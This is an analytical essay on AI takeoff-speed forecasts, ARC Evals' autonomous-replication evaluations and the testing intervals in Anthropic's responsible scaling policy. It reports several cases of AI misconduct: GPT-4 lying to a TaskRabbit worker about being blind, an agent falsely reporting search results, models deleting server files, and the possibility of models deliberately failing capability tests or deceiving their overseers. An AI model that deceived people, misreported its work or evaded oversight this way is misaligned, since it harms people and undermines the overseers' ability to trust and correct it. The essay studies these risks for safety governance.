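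Kokotajlo, who had helped to explain the model, showed how much its results depend on these choices. Davidson's best guess was that training AGI with 2020 algorithms would take 10^36 operations. Kokotajlo used 3 × 10^29, about three million times fewer. He also doubled *r* for software to 2.5, which he thought fitted the evidence better, and cut the gap from 10,000-fold to a hundredfold. In the model, AI could automate all cognitive tasks in 2044 with Davidson's inputs. With Kokotajlo's, it could do 4 percent of AI research in 2024 and 32 percent in 2026, and progress became explosive in mid-2028.

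Kokotajlo noted that this was close to what he had already expected. He had based that expectation on a similar training requirement, so the match is not independent support for it. Still, two people can use the same model and disagree by sixteen years about the date. The length of takeoff varies less. When Davidson reduced the median training requirement 100,000-fold, the median takeoff fell only from 2.9 years to 1.7.

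### Continuity as an assumption

Davidson assumed that AI would progress continuously, so his result is not evidence that it will. One of the model's inputs is a curve that gives the share of tasks AI can do at each level of effective compute. Davidson chose 10^32 operations for 20 percent and 10^36 for 100 percent, and filled in the rest by a method he called "pretty hacky". With these inputs, the model's code puts 10 percent at about 1.4 × 10^31 and 50 percent at about 5 × 10^33, then joins the points smoothly. A user can make the curve steeper by choosing a smaller gap between the 20 and 100 percent points, but a jump can appear in the simulations only if someone builds it into the model.

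He separately estimated about a 6 percent chance of a jump around the human range of ability, using AI Impacts' cut-off of ten years of progress at once. He found the specific arguments for a jump unconvincing, but cautioned that they had not been the focus of his research.

Davidson's slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, describe takeoff as "pretty fast" even though the model contains no discontinuities. Leaving aside sudden jumps, he put the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year at about 15 percent, and of one shorter than five years at about 60 percent. He agreed with Christiano that takeoff would probably be continuous, but did not agree that it would therefore be slow.

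A 10,000-fold gap leaves room for several rounds of tests for a capability gate, even at the fourfold intervals that Anthropic later chose. Readiness is more worrying, because better security might take a year or two, which would use up much of a three-year takeoff. The useful warning period could also be shorter than the takeoff, because clear signs of danger might appear only after AI can do 20 percent of tasks, and AI might be able to overpower humanity before it can do all of them.

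Davidson also described how a single purchase of chips could leave little time to prepare. A company might buy most of a leading chipmaker's output for a year and make its next training run 100 times larger than any before it. If the gap were only a hundredfold, that run would cross it. The company could pause partway through to test the model, but everyone else would have only the length of the run to prepare.

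The model also poorly predicts the abilities that gates are meant to detect. It can estimate when AI could do 30 percent of research and development, but Davidson listed deception and an AI's awareness of its own situation among the things the model cannot predict.

Davidson thanked Christiano and Karnofsky, two of the people behind responsible scaling policies, for feedback on this work. In March 2023, six months before the first policy, GovAI also hosted Davidson's talk *What a Compute-centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. Christiano and Karnofsky had therefore probably met the argument that takeoff could be continuous and still leave little time, but there is no evidence that they designed any part of the policies in response. Davidson wrote that humanity "definitely should" slow down between AGI and superintelligence, but he did not propose company policies until 2025.

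### Criticisms and replies

The reviewer thought the model was close to the best this kind of analysis could achieve, but compared it to an attempt in 1750 to forecast the industrial revolution. The model had dozens of inputs, and nobody had checked its predictions against events. The reviewer suggested starting the model in 2012 to see how well it predicted the next ten years.

The reviewer also objected to the concept of effective compute. Davidson calculated it by multiplying software by hardware, which assumes that a better algorithm is worth the same factor at any scale. But experiments comparing transformers, the type of neural network behind modern language models, with an older type called LSTMs had found that the advantage of transformers grew with the amount of computation. At that rate, the advantage would become about 150 times larger between 10^24 and 10^36 operations. Ngo had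 also argued that a good idea might be worth more in a larger model. If so, a developer that spaces its tests by effective compute could badly underestimate how much a new method has improved its models.

The reviewer also thought that one more trick like chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, might be enough to reach AGI within the decade. Davidson had partly allowed for this. He cited an OpenAI experiment in which generating 100 solutions to a maths problem and picking the best helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. When he let longer thinking replace some training, AGI arrived about five years earlier in his model. But he treated longer thinking as a smooth substitute for training, whereas the reviewer worried about a sudden change in what models can do.

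Another critic examined the code and found that raising the computation required for the hardest tasks lowers it for the easiest. If a user sets the requirement for AGI to 1,000 times Davidson's estimate but leaves the requirement for 20 percent of tasks unchanged, the model spreads out the difficulty of all tasks, including those below 20 percent. AI then reaches the 6 percent that triggers the surge in investment about two and a half years sooner. Davidson replied that if tasks are close together in difficulty above 20 percent, they are probably close together below it too. This is plausible, but most users would not notice they were making that assumption.

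One reader doubted that there was much evidence for growth models of this kind. Davidson replied that the alternative was to extend past trends, which would underestimate progress if investment rose much faster than before. He thought his method fitted the data better than the alternatives, and he had used wide ranges for the returns to research. His reply is a good defence of the method against simple extrapolation, but it doesn't show that the relationship will hold when AI does most of the research.

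Some historical evidence also supports a slower takeoff. AI took decades to go from beginner to champion in chess, Go and draughts, so it may seem unlikely to cross the human range in most jobs within ten years. Davidson, who did not consider the matter settled, suggested that the range among professional players is much narrower than the range from beginner to champion, that these games had attracted less investment, and that AI systems had not helped with the research.

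### Later models

Davidson had acknowledged that his model didn't explain why companies would choose to invest. Epoch AI's model, *GATE* (2025), also lets AI take on more tasks by using more computation when it runs, and it adds the costs of expanding computing capacity and other capital quickly. Even so, world output grows by 23 percent in 2027 in its default scenario, faster than the 19 percent needed for Christiano's four-year doubling. The figure startled the hosts of the podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*. The economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) instead calibrated a model of automation to the history of American industries. They found that machines' productivity at particular tasks had grown at least three percentage points a year faster than people's, though they called their numbers preliminary. METR (2026) built a simpler model of AI research alone, in which most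 simulated futures reach 99 percent automation by the early to mid-2030s. A reader who added bottlenecks to METR's model found that they delayed this by only about two years. The pace of computing growth and the assumed shape of the automation curve mattered more.

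## How ARC Evals arrived at responsible scaling policies (2022–2023)

Davidson's forecasting model could estimate when AI would be able to do a given share of research, but not when an AI system would become able to deceive people. In 2022 Christiano's Alignment Research Center started a project, later known as ARC Evals, to test AI models directly for dangerous abilities. Beth Barnes ran it, reporting to Christiano and taking advice from Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy.

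### The rule in 2022

In a job advertisement for the project, the Alignment Research Center said it wanted to create measurements that AI companies could build commitments around. A company that reached "capability threshold X" would follow the rule "don't train a larger model until you've hit alignment threshold Y". The center used the same wording in a hiring thread that ran from May to September 2022, so it had proposed the central rule of a responsible scaling policy about a year or more before Anthropic adopted the first such policy.

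Kulveit published his argument for tripwires in the same year, and derived it from the assumption that progress is continuous. The advertisement instead gives a more practical reason: companies will need a procedure once their models are nearly capable of causing a catastrophe, and that procedure will need good measurements.

The team planned to test how predictable progress was by using one generation of models to predict what the next could do. It would start with past generations so that it could check the predictions. The results would have been evidence about whether a developer can foresee a dangerous ability, and therefore about how far to trust any safety buffer.

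In December 2022, Christiano saw no reason to think that AI systems would seize power to get more reward without some earlier warning, either smaller incidents in the real world or laboratory experiments in which a model overpowered a weak overseer. The experiments could give warning even if the behaviour changed abruptly. A model might behave well until it could disable its overseer, then succeed on its first attempt, and researchers who saw this in a toy setting would know that a stronger model might do the same. Christiano thought such evidence would persuade the leading companies to slow down, though probably not for more than a year or two. One of his main worries was a deceptive model that gave no warning even in the laboratory.

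In his 2018 essay, the warning came from weaker AI transforming the economy. By 2022 he also expected researchers to produce warnings on purpose, by giving a weak model an even weaker overseer.

### Why Barnes tested for replication

In the 2023 conference talk *Safety evaluations and standards for AI*, Barnes started from a hypothetical catastrophe and worked backwards to its causes. Somebody must have decided to build or release the AI system responsible. Most likely they either wrongly thought it was safe, or knew it was risky but felt that a competitor would otherwise do something worse. Accurate tests would prevent the mistake about safety. They would also reduce the competitive pressure if every company had agreed on what to do when a model failed a test.

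Her team concentrated on a single test of whether a model could keep running on a rented server, obtain money and computing power, and use them to make more copies of itself. The team called this autonomous replication. The researchers connected a language model to a program that let it run commands, reason in writing and hand subtasks to copies of itself. They then gave it tasks that autonomous replication would require, such as setting up a language model on a new server or writing a convincing fraudulent email.

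OpenAI's text-davinci-003, one of the best public models at the time, was far from succeeding. The researchers asked it to modify its own program to display how much more text it could handle. It sensibly assigned a copy of itself to find the relevant code. The copy's search found nothing, but it reported matches and summarized them. The model also tended to delete all the files on the server it was running on. Barnes nevertheless pointed out that a few years earlier it would hardly have made sense to ask whether a language model could replicate itself, whereas now one could list the steps at which it failed.

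Barnes chose replication because many of the most plausible routes to catastrophe include a stage in which a model spreads and becomes hard to shut down. She also expected replication to come early. In a scenario of "recursive self-improvement and a very fast take off", she said, a model ought to be able to add a simple reminder to its own program before it could improve itself in general. She added in her draft slides that most other threats require similar core skills, including planning, understanding one's situation and getting things done on a computer.

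Christiano had made an argument of the same form in 2018, when he said that an AI mediocre at improving itself would come before one that was great at it. Barnes did not cite him. Her version rests on fewer assumptions, because it concerns only the order in which abilities appear, not economic growth. But it has the weakness Yudkowsky found in Christiano's. If replication comes only a few days, or a small increase in effective compute, before catastrophe, testing for replication gives little useful warning.

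The order can also be wrong for particular dangers. Barnes acknowledged that a model might help someone build a biological weapon without being able to run a server, or might influence millions of users through conversation alone. A test for replication could miss both. This is one reason a responsible scaling policy needs several tests, each with its own precursor.

### Estimating the distance to the threshold

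A pass-or-fail test doesn't show how close a failing model came to passing. Barnes's researchers therefore sometimes corrected a model's mistake and let it continue. A model that finished the task after three corrections was probably close to succeeding alone, but if each correction exposed several new failures, it was probably still far away. The corrections gave a rough estimate of how much a model still had to improve, but a developer deciding when to test again needs that estimate in effective compute, and nobody had an established way to convert corrections into compute.

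The researchers also made the threshold easier to reach. *Autonomous replication and adaptation*, a proposal for defining the threshold, explains that nobody can test in a laboratory whether a model would really avoid shutdown or accumulate billions of dollars. The test instead checks whether a model can go from one copy to a few, on the assumption that a model able to do this could go on to make many. A model that crosses such a threshold may still be some way from causing a catastrophe, which adds to the safety buffer.

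Barnes also thought researchers could get "pretty smooth lines" when an ability seemed to appear suddenly between one model generation and the next. Developers save copies of a model throughout training, so researchers can test the copies in between. Testing more often does make a steep curve easier to follow, but it cannot smooth out a real jump, and tests run on saved copies after training has finished come too late to stop one.

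Barnes was also less worried than Yudkowsky that a model might fail tests on purpose. Researchers can train the model on the test task and see whether it improves. To keep its ability hidden, the model would have to prevent that training from working, which she thought only a very advanced system could do.

All this made the tests slow and expensive. People had to play the part of anyone the model tried to deceive, and sometimes had to judge whether the model had completed its task. Barnes did not think the cost mattered much, since a company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run could reasonably spend a few percent of that on checking the model. She was more concerned that the results depended on the judgment of the person running the test, who might like or dislike the company.

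### Testing GPT-4 and Claude

OpenAI gave ARC Evals access to GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, and Anthropic did the same with Claude and Claude 2. According to Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* (2023), ARC Evals concluded in each case that the versions it tested did not have sufficiently dangerous abilities.

The GPT-4 tests did produce one well-known example of a milder ability. The model messaged a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to ask for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model reasoned that it should not admit this and claimed to have a vision impairment. It had some help with this, and it was ineffective at the full replication task. But a capability gate relies on precursors of this kind, in which a weak system under observation does part of something that would be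 dangerous in a stronger one.

The conclusion was less reassuring about what the models might do after further work. ARC Evals said in an early version of its home page that its tests were not yet robust, and that it had not yet fine-tuned models to correct some of their weaknesses. Someone who stole a model, or had permission to modify it, could do that fine-tuning.

Barnes and Christiano co-wrote the team's first public report, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023). The researchers gave four simple agents twelve tasks, and the agents completed only the easiest. Kinniment and colleagues still warned that this result gave no good assurance about the next generation of models, which might use 100 times as much effective compute, unless developers also tested those models partway through training.

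A hundredfold increase is a little more than three fourfold steps. ARC Evals was thus already expressing the problem in effective compute. It wanted intermediate tests because an ability might go from nearly absent to dangerous in a single generation, so it was not relying on gradual progress between generations.

In another job advertisement, *ARC Evals' Generalist Software Engineer, Web Dev and ML focus*, the team took credit for people now taking it for granted that developers should test for replication. Several companies had pledged to do so in commitments that the White House announced in July 2023. However, a pledge to test is only part of a gate, because it leaves open what the company will do if the model passes.

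### From safety standards to scaling policies

In February 2023, Karnofsky announced in *Taking a leave of absence from Open Philanthropy* that he would take about three months away, starting on March 8, to work directly on AI safety. He would begin with "safety standards", which he defined as documented expectations that AI companies won't build or deploy systems that tests show to be too risky. Companies would enforce these themselves at first, and governments might do so later. He said that some AI companies were very interested, and that he wanted to help ARC and others write standards that major companies would sign.

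ARC Evals said on its early home page that it was not yet sure whether it would establish standards. It suggested that a model able to replicate might need strong security against theft, monitoring that would quickly catch unintended actions, and evidence that it consistently did what its developers and users wanted. Barnes had described how such standards could become binding. A few friendly companies would adopt a good set before governments became heavily involved, and regulators could then make those existing standards mandatory.

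The name "responsible scaling" came into use during 2023. When ARC Evals published its page about responsible scaling policies on September 26, it could cite uses of the phrase by a California state senator, British technology secretary Michelle Donelan, and Anthropic, which had released its policy a week earlier.

### The five components

METR, as ARC Evals is now called, lists five things that a good policy should cover:

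- **Limits:** which observations about dangerous abilities would mean that it is, or might well be, unsafe to continue scaling
- **Protections:** which of the developer's present safeguards are necessary to contain the risk
- **Evaluation:** how the developer will promptly catch early warning signs
- **Response:** whether the developer is prepared to pause, and to handle a dangerous model with enough caution, if it cannot improve its protections quickly
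- **Accountability:** how outsiders can check that the developer is keeping its commitments, and how it will avoid changing them in a rushed or secretive way

METR uses replication as an example of how these fit together. The limit is reached when a model can acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to new obstacles. Criminals or hostile governments could use such a model as a computer worm that deceives people as well as exploiting software flaws. It might grow to millions of copies, and could be impractical to shut down if even a few people helped it. The main protection is therefore security good enough to keep anyone from stealing the weights and to keep the model from copying them out itself. The developer tests for the ability regularly. If it appears before the security is ready, the developer confines the model to extremely secure settings, pauses further development, or both.

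A company could write down its limits and protections without any opinion on takeoff. Evaluation does depend on takeoff, because a developer can catch early warning signs only if they appear. The response depends on how much time is left, since a pause by one company helps only if that company can improve its protections before someone else builds a similar model.

Neither Christiano's 2018 essay nor Kulveit's post has a counterpart to accountability, which addresses the possibility that a company will see the warning and ignore it. That could happen at any speed of takeoff.

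### The evidence of descent from the forecasts

Christiano is the strongest documented link between continuous-takeoff forecasting and responsible scaling policies. METR credits him with much of their content and design, and Barnes reported to him while her team developed them. METR also thanks Karnofsky and Chris Painter for help with "framing and language".

Karnofsky is a link between the policies and Davidson's work. According to Open Philanthropy's *Holden Karnofsky is leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment*, he helped run the organization through July 2023. It published Davidson's report that January. Davidson thanked both Christiano and Karnofsky for feedback. He had the basic model working in a spreadsheet by December 2021, before ARC advertised for people to test AI models, so the forecast came early enough to have influenced the policies. Karnofsky now works on the design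 of Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, according to the Berkman Klein Center's profile *Holden Karnofsky*.

But METR's page cites no forecast of takeoff. It describes the policies as a way of keeping protections ahead of dangerous abilities, however quickly those abilities arrive. Barnes's argument that replication should come before general self-improvement was the closest anyone on the team came to basing part of the design on an expectation about takeoff. Working under Christiano probably made this way of thinking familiar to her, though the argument is simple enough that she could have thought of it herself. She offered it to people who expected a very fast takeoff, so it does not show that she expected a slow one.

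Elsewhere, the same people expressed more worry about speed than confidence in gradual progress. ARC Evals wrote on its home page that it was hard to predict when and how AI would change the world, and that "given how quickly things could play out" nobody should wait and see whether dangers appeared. In 2022 Karnofsky worked out what a company and an international agency should do if transformative AI arrived in a world otherwise much like the present. This was a simplifying assumption, but it resembles Bostrom's picture more than Christiano's. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *How AI could take over the world*, he explained why people cannot rely on solving the problems gradually as they come up, the way they usually do with new technologies.

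Anthropic, which was working with ARC Evals on its tests, likewise wrote in March 2023 that signs of a pessimistic scenario "may be sudden and hard to spot". It hoped to anticipate sudden failures by training harmful tendencies into models too small to be dangerous. In AXRP's *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024), Barnes summed up her organisation's purpose as making sure that dangerous AI does not take the world by surprise.

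These statements are consistent with Christiano's forecast, since he had always said that a continuous takeoff could be fast. But they suggest that the designers may have wanted tests not only because they expected smooth progress, which would make tests work, but also because they feared surprises that nothing else would warn them about.

### Other sources of the idea

People outside ARC Evals were also considering pauses that depend on test results. In May 2023, Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind and colleagues published a paper on testing models for extreme risks, which Alaga and Schuett called the only introductory paper on dangerous capability evaluations at the time. The paper advised developers to plan for possible pauses, for example by having other work ready for idle computers and by not promising release dates. Because Christiano co-wrote the paper and it came well after ARC's advertisement,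 it is better evidence that the idea was spreading than that anyone arrived at it independently.

Alaga and Schuett's own proposal is a better example of a separate route. They worked at GovAI, a research centre for AI governance, and published on September 30, four days after ARC Evals. Alaga had worked on the proposal as a winter fellow there, so much of the thinking probably predates ARC Evals' page. They proposed that whenever a model fails a set of tests, its developer should pause work on it and similar models and tell other developers, who would pause too. Everyone would resume only after analysing the ability behind the failure and taking adequate precautions.

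A shared pause addresses METR's worry that careful companies might stop while careless ones rushed ahead. But competitors who agree to stop developing a product may be breaking antitrust law. Alaga and Schuett considered four versions: companies could pause voluntarily under public pressure, make a formal agreement, let a single auditor test all their models, or wait for a law that required them to pause.

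Alaga and Schuett arrived at a capability gate by starting from the observation that new abilities can emerge "unintentionally and unpredictably" as models grow, which is almost the opposite of Kulveit's starting point. A person can therefore propose a capability gate without believing in continuous takeoff, and this weakens the case for treating the forecasts as its origin. Whether a gate can work against truly unpredictable abilities is a separate question.

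The idea also had expert support. In a survey of 51 experts that Alaga and Schuett cite, 98 percent agreed that companies should test their models for dangerous abilities, and 93 percent agreed that companies should pause development if they found sufficiently dangerous ones.

The public debate about a pause also affected how people understood the policies. An open letter in March 2023 called on all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. That pause would have begun on a set date, regardless of test results. *RSPs are pauses done right* presents responsible scaling policies as the concrete proposal that advocates of a pause had failed to offer. Akash Wasil, who was disappointed by the policies, reported that some people saw them as a deliberate attempt to dilute the debate and let companies keep scaling. Wasil was not convinced of this, but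 wanted ARC, Anthropic and other supporters to do more to earn trust.

ARC Evals edited its page on October 26 after similar complaints. Readers had worried that the page would seem to recommend conditional pauses as a good substitute for regulation or for an immediate worldwide pause. In the new version, ARC Evals says that voluntary commitments will not be enough and that it does not intend them to replace regulation.

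### "If the evaluations are sufficiently accurate"

METR still maintained that a rule for pausing should appeal to worried and unworried people alike, "if the evaluations are sufficiently accurate".

Barnes had explained that companies might accept such a rule because people who disagree about AI often expect different things to happen. A company can therefore promise to stop at a sign of danger that it does not expect to see, which is in effect a bet it expects to win. Christiano and Yudkowsky had found it hard to agree on bets about takeoff, partly because Yudkowsky could win a bet on economic growth only if a catastrophe came first. A conditional commitment avoids that difficulty because it takes effect at the warning sign rather than after a catastrophe.

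But a gate needs more than accurate tests. Even a perfect test measures only the current model, so there must also be a precursor to detect, and the developer must test often enough to catch it. METR's phrase assumes there is a precursor and omits the frequency of testing. It also omits readiness, since a company can know exactly what a model can do and still lack a secure data centre.

Real tests also make mistakes, and the two groups would object to different ones. Suppose 4 models in 100 are dangerous, and a test catches 3 of them but also raises a false alarm for 12 of the 96 safe ones. A developer following the rule would halt 15 times, 12 of them needlessly. Someone who thought the danger exaggerated would object to the needless halts, while someone who feared extinction would object to the one dangerous model the test missed. Both could reasonably call the test too inaccurate, but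 they would want to change it in opposite directions. Alaga and Schuett left open how to balance these concerns. They wanted a very high threshold because a pause is so disruptive, but they also thought it crucial not to miss a dangerous model.

Under this rule, development continues until a test finds danger, so a weak test favours people who want to continue. ARC Evals had described a stricter approach on its home page. It treated a model's inability to replicate as one example of a "safety argument", a simple, checkable case that a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Once that argument no longer held, the developer would need another good one or would have to ask whether building more capable systems was an unacceptable risk. Because a weak test cannot support a safety argument, it would be a reason to stop under this approach.

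Responsible scaling policies may also appeal less to unworried people as models improve. Suppose a company thinks there is a 2 percent chance that it will have to pause, and that a pause would cost $1 billion. The expected cost of its promise is $20 million, which might be a reasonable price for public trust. If its models come close to the threshold and the chance rises to 50 percent in its estimate, the expected cost rises to $500 million. The company then has a strong incentive to change the policy shortly before it might require a pause.

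## Anthropic's first policy and its evaluation intervals (September 2023)

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy was the first to specify how often a developer would test its models for dangerous abilities and how far below the danger point it would set the tests. Anthropic committed to testing after every fourfold increase in effective compute and every three months, and aimed for a sixfold safety buffer. With these numbers, we can calculate how gradual progress must be for the tests to give warning in time.

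### The safety levels

An AI Safety Level is a set of protections, though people also use the term for the models that need them. The protections include containment measures, which a company needs before it may train or keep a model, and deployment measures, which it needs before anyone, including its own staff, may use the model.

| Level | Models at this level | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
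| ASL-1 | Obviously pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program or a language model from 2018 | None |
| ASL-2 | Show early signs of dangerous abilities, as Anthropic thought Claude 2 did | Security against opportunistic thieves, training to refuse harmful requests, and tests for signs of ASL-3 |
| ASL-3 | Substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or can act autonomously at a low level | Security that would probably stop any thief without a state's resources, and release only after experts have tried and failed to get catastrophic help from the model |
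| ASL-4 | Left undefined | Left undefined |

Anthropic measured a model's risks against a world without advanced AI. A model could therefore drop from ASL-3 to ASL-2 if defences against biological attack improved, but not because a competitor had released an equally dangerous model. Anthropic included that restriction to avoid a "race to the bottom".

In *Responsible Scaling*, Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues (2024) compared the policy with British government guidance. They found the policy's thresholds too vague to verify, because experts could easily disagree about what counts as a substantial increase in risk. They suggested using absolute probabilities, as other industries do. The maximum tolerated risks they found for accidents that kill at least a thousand people ranged from one in 10,000 to one in 10 billion a year. Anthropic's tentative idea for ASL-4 was that AI would have become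 the main source of risk in an area such as biological weapons. One estimate puts the existing risk of a biological attack that kills at least a thousand people above one in 100 a year, so AI could add a risk a hundred times the highest of those limits before a model reached ASL-4.

Vague thresholds are also a problem for the safety buffer, because a developer cannot know that its warning sign is a factor of six below the threshold without knowing where the threshold is.

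### Where the biosafety analogy breaks down

Specialists can study the existing pathogens covered by the highest biosafety levels and decide how to contain each one, but nobody has built the systems that the higher AI levels cover. Anthropic described its approach as "building the airplane while flying it" and expected to need levels beyond the four used in biology. When it launched the policy, it said that the biosafety system is relatively stable, whereas its own would almost certainly need rapid revision.

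Anthropic promised to define its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) one at a time. Once a test for ASL-3 triggered, it would not continue training until it had defined ASL-4 and written tests for that level's warning signs. It would define ASL-5 before training ASL-4 models, and so on. Nick Joseph, a co-founder of Anthropic who runs part of its model training, defended this approach in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours. He said people had long been bad at identifying the ability that would make AI dangerous, and had once expected a program that mastered chess to be as smart as a person. A developer learns more about what to test for as it gets closer to a level.

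Defining levels one at a time works only if models pass through them one at a time, because a model that jumped from ASL-2 to ASL-4 would exist before anyone had decided how to protect it. Anthropic also hoped to use the most powerful models at each level to develop protections for the next, which requires those models to be available for a while before stronger ones arrive. In 2022, Kulveit had based the same hope on continuous progress. Anthropic did not cite him, and the idea is simple enough that both could have had it independently.

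Even if AI capabilities rose step by step, there could be too little time to prepare. In its early thoughts about ASL-4, Anthropic wanted security that would make stealing the model prohibitively costly even for a state that had help from Anthropic employees and from the model itself. It expected this security to take new research and "multiple years of advance planning". The policy did not require a definition of ASL-4 until a test for ASL-3 had triggered, so Anthropic published its early guesses partly to let preparations start sooner.

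### What would count as a warning sign

Anthropic described its autonomy test in the most detail. It listed five example tasks that would each take a competent specialist roughly two to eight hours, including writing a simple worm that would spread across a small network of almost undefended test machines and adding a feature to a popular open-source program. The model would get ten attempts at each task, at up to about $1,000 an attempt, and one success would count as a pass. Anthropic would treat passing at least half the tasks as a warning sign of ASL-3.

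This standard is lenient, so it errs towards raising the alarm. A model with a 10 percent chance of success on each attempt would pass a given task about 65 percent of the time, and one with a 5 percent chance would pass about 40 percent. Anthropic's reason was that somebody could probably improve a model that succeeds one time in ten to succeed much more often.

Anthropic chose the pass mark of one half to provide the safety buffer, but it gave no evidence that a model at that mark would need six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. A later exchange suggests that it thought about the buffer in terms of task difficulty. In May 2024, a reader of Anthropic's reflections on the policy guessed that the early-warning tests were set at least a factor of six below the danger point. An Anthropic employee replied that they were easier versions of the tests for the dangerous ability,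 so any model that failed the easy version would also fail the hard one. For example, an easier version might leave out the step of registering a misspelled web address.

Making a task easier by leaving out a step brings the warning forward, but how far depends on the step. If models learn to register a web address at about the same time as they learn the rest of the task, leaving out that step adds almost nothing to the buffer.

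For biological weapons, Anthropic was still working with specialists to decide which abilities mattered and how to test for them. It acknowledged disagreement at every stage, including over what increase in risk would be meaningful.

### What happens when a test triggers

If Anthropic already has the containment measures for the next level, it activates them and continues training. If it doesn't, it pauses and investigates the model. The policy sets out what it should do in each of four cases:

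- **The test was too cautious.** Anthropic writes a new test and changes the policy, with the approval of its board, before training resumes.
- **The model is close to the next level.** Training stays paused until Anthropic has defined that level and put its containment measures in place.
- **The model has already passed the next level.** Anthropic immediately locks down access to the weights. Senior staff, including the chief executive and the head of information security, decide whether the danger justifies deleting them. Anthropic then investigates the failure and changes the policy, for instance by testing more often.
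- **A model already in use turns out to be more capable than the tests had shown.** Anthropic stops offering it to new customers and checks existing uses for serious risks.

Anthropic's instructions for a model that has already passed the next level show that the company did not assume that progress would be gradual. It called ensuring that no model crossed a threshold during training "a difficult task", because developers build models in a few distinct sizes and find it hard to test them partway through. By the time these instructions apply, the dangerous weights exist and may have only ASL-2 security. Deleting them would solve that problem, but the company would lose a training run it had already paid for.

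The case of an overcautious test is easier to abuse. To conclude that a test was too cautious, Anthropic would have to judge that the model was more than a factor of six below the threshold, which nobody can measure directly, and it would make that judgment while an expensive training run stood idle. Board approval protects somewhat against wishful thinking, but the board also has a financial interest in the company.

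Anthropic also said it might substantially loosen the restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that it was about to cause a global catastrophe. It would do this only in consultation with governments.

### The arithmetic of the buffer

Suppose the warning test triggers at an effective compute of *W* and the danger begins at 6*W*. In the worst case, Anthropic tests a model just below *W* and finds nothing. The next test comes after a fourfold increase, just below 4*W*. From there, effective compute must grow by a factor of at least 1.5 before the model becomes dangerous.

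The margin is usually larger. If the last test before *W* is equally likely to fall anywhere between *W*/4 and *W* on a logarithmic scale, the median position of the next test is 2*W*, which leaves a margin of a factor of three.

If the danger really begins at 3*W*, the test can come too late, because the model may pass 3*W* before the test just below 4*W*. In general, if the danger begins at *b* times *W*, with *b* between 1 and 4, the chance that the first test after the warning sign comes too late is

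1 − ln *b* / ln 4

| Danger begins at | Chance that the test comes too late |
|---|---|
| 6*W* | 0 |
| 4*W* | 0 |
| 3*W* | 21% |
| 2*W* | 50% |
| 1.5*W* | 71% |

These figures assume that each test is instant, but Anthropic chose a buffer larger than the testing interval so that training could continue during evaluations. If effective compute grows by a factor *g* during an evaluation, the danger must begin beyond 4*g* times *W*. With a sixfold buffer, *g* must stay below 1.5.

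How long that takes depends on the size of the training run. If a run lasts 100 days, uses computation at a constant rate and ends at 6*W*, it passes *W* on day 17 and 4*W* on day 67, which leaves evaluators 33 days in the worst case. A run of the same length that is ten times larger, ending at 60*W*, passes 4*W* on day 7 and reaches the danger point of 6*W* on day 10. That leaves a little over three days, which is too short for a trial with human volunteers, so the developer would have to pause the run to finish testing. This calculation assumes that a partly trained model is equal to a smaller finished one, but Anthropic warned that abilities might not rise so neatly during training.

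Joseph told 80,000 Hours that it would be "really scary" if only a week's training separated the warning tests from the dangerous ability. He said Anthropic had set its tests far enough below that ability to leave some time, but he didn't say how it had worked out the distance.

The three-month rule could widen the margin. At Amodei's figure of eightfold annual growth, computation increases about 1.7-fold in three months, so testing at least that often would ensure a test by 1.7*W* and leave a margin of about 3.5. But Anthropic introduced the rule to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools, and a reader of its 2024 reflections pointed out that the policy did not make clear whether the rule applied during training or only afterwards. The margin could therefore be 1.5 or 3.5, depending on how Anthropic interpreted the rule. In any case, the computation used in a large training run can grow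 far more than 1.7-fold in three months. Anthropic later doubled the interval to six months, which *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* calls weaker than the original.

Retesting matters because new techniques can use up the buffer without any further training. In the experiment Davidson cited, picking the best of 100 answers improved performance as much as a 30-fold increase in model size. If someone found a similar technique for a dangerous task after testing, the gain could exceed the whole sixfold buffer. Anderson-Samways and colleagues cited a finding that models perform better when offered a $300,000 tip. A test shows the minimum a model can do, and people who later use or steal the model may get more out of it.

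### How often the tests would come during takeoff

Davidson's model gives a rough idea of how many warnings this schedule might provide. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), his best guess was that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do a fifth of them. That gap spans about 6.6 of Anthropic's fourfold testing intervals (ln 10,000 / ln 4). If effective compute grew steadily and crossed the gap in three years, his median estimate for takeoff, a test would come every 5.4 months.

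However, the 10,000-fold gap and the three-year takeoff come from different runs of the model. With a 10,000-fold gap and his other best guesses, takeoff lasted about five years, which would put the tests nine months apart. The simulations that gave a median takeoff of three years had a median gap of only about 2,000-fold, or five and a half intervals, which would put the tests six or seven months apart.

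Growth would accelerate in all of these cases, because AI would be speeding up its own development. In the median simulation results, software and computation per dollar both double about every 1.2 years when full automation is two years away. A year later, software doubles every 0.2 years and computation per dollar every 0.3. The table applies these rates to Anthropic's evaluation schedule. It leaves out growth in spending, which would shorten the times further.

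| | Two years before full automation | One year before |
|---|---|---|
| Time for a fourfold increase | 14 months | 3 months |
| Time for a sixfold increase | 19 months | 4 months |
| Time for a 1.5-fold increase | 4 months | 26 days |

The number of tests stays the same, because Anthropic spaces them by effective compute instead of by date, but the time between a warning and the danger shrinks. A month-long evaluation would finish comfortably within the worst-case margin of 1.5-fold growth in effective compute at the earlier rate, but at the later rate effective compute would grow about 1.6-fold during that month.

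Building protections would be harder than testing. If better security takes a year or two to build, a company that started when the test triggered might finish within a 19-month buffer, but not within a four-month one. Anthropic suggested it might test after every twofold increase at higher levels. This would raise the worst-case margin from 1.5-fold to threefold, so warnings would come earlier, but the whole sixfold buffer would still pass in four months. After that, only a pause would help. Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause, but other developers would be free to continue.

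### How gradual progress has to be

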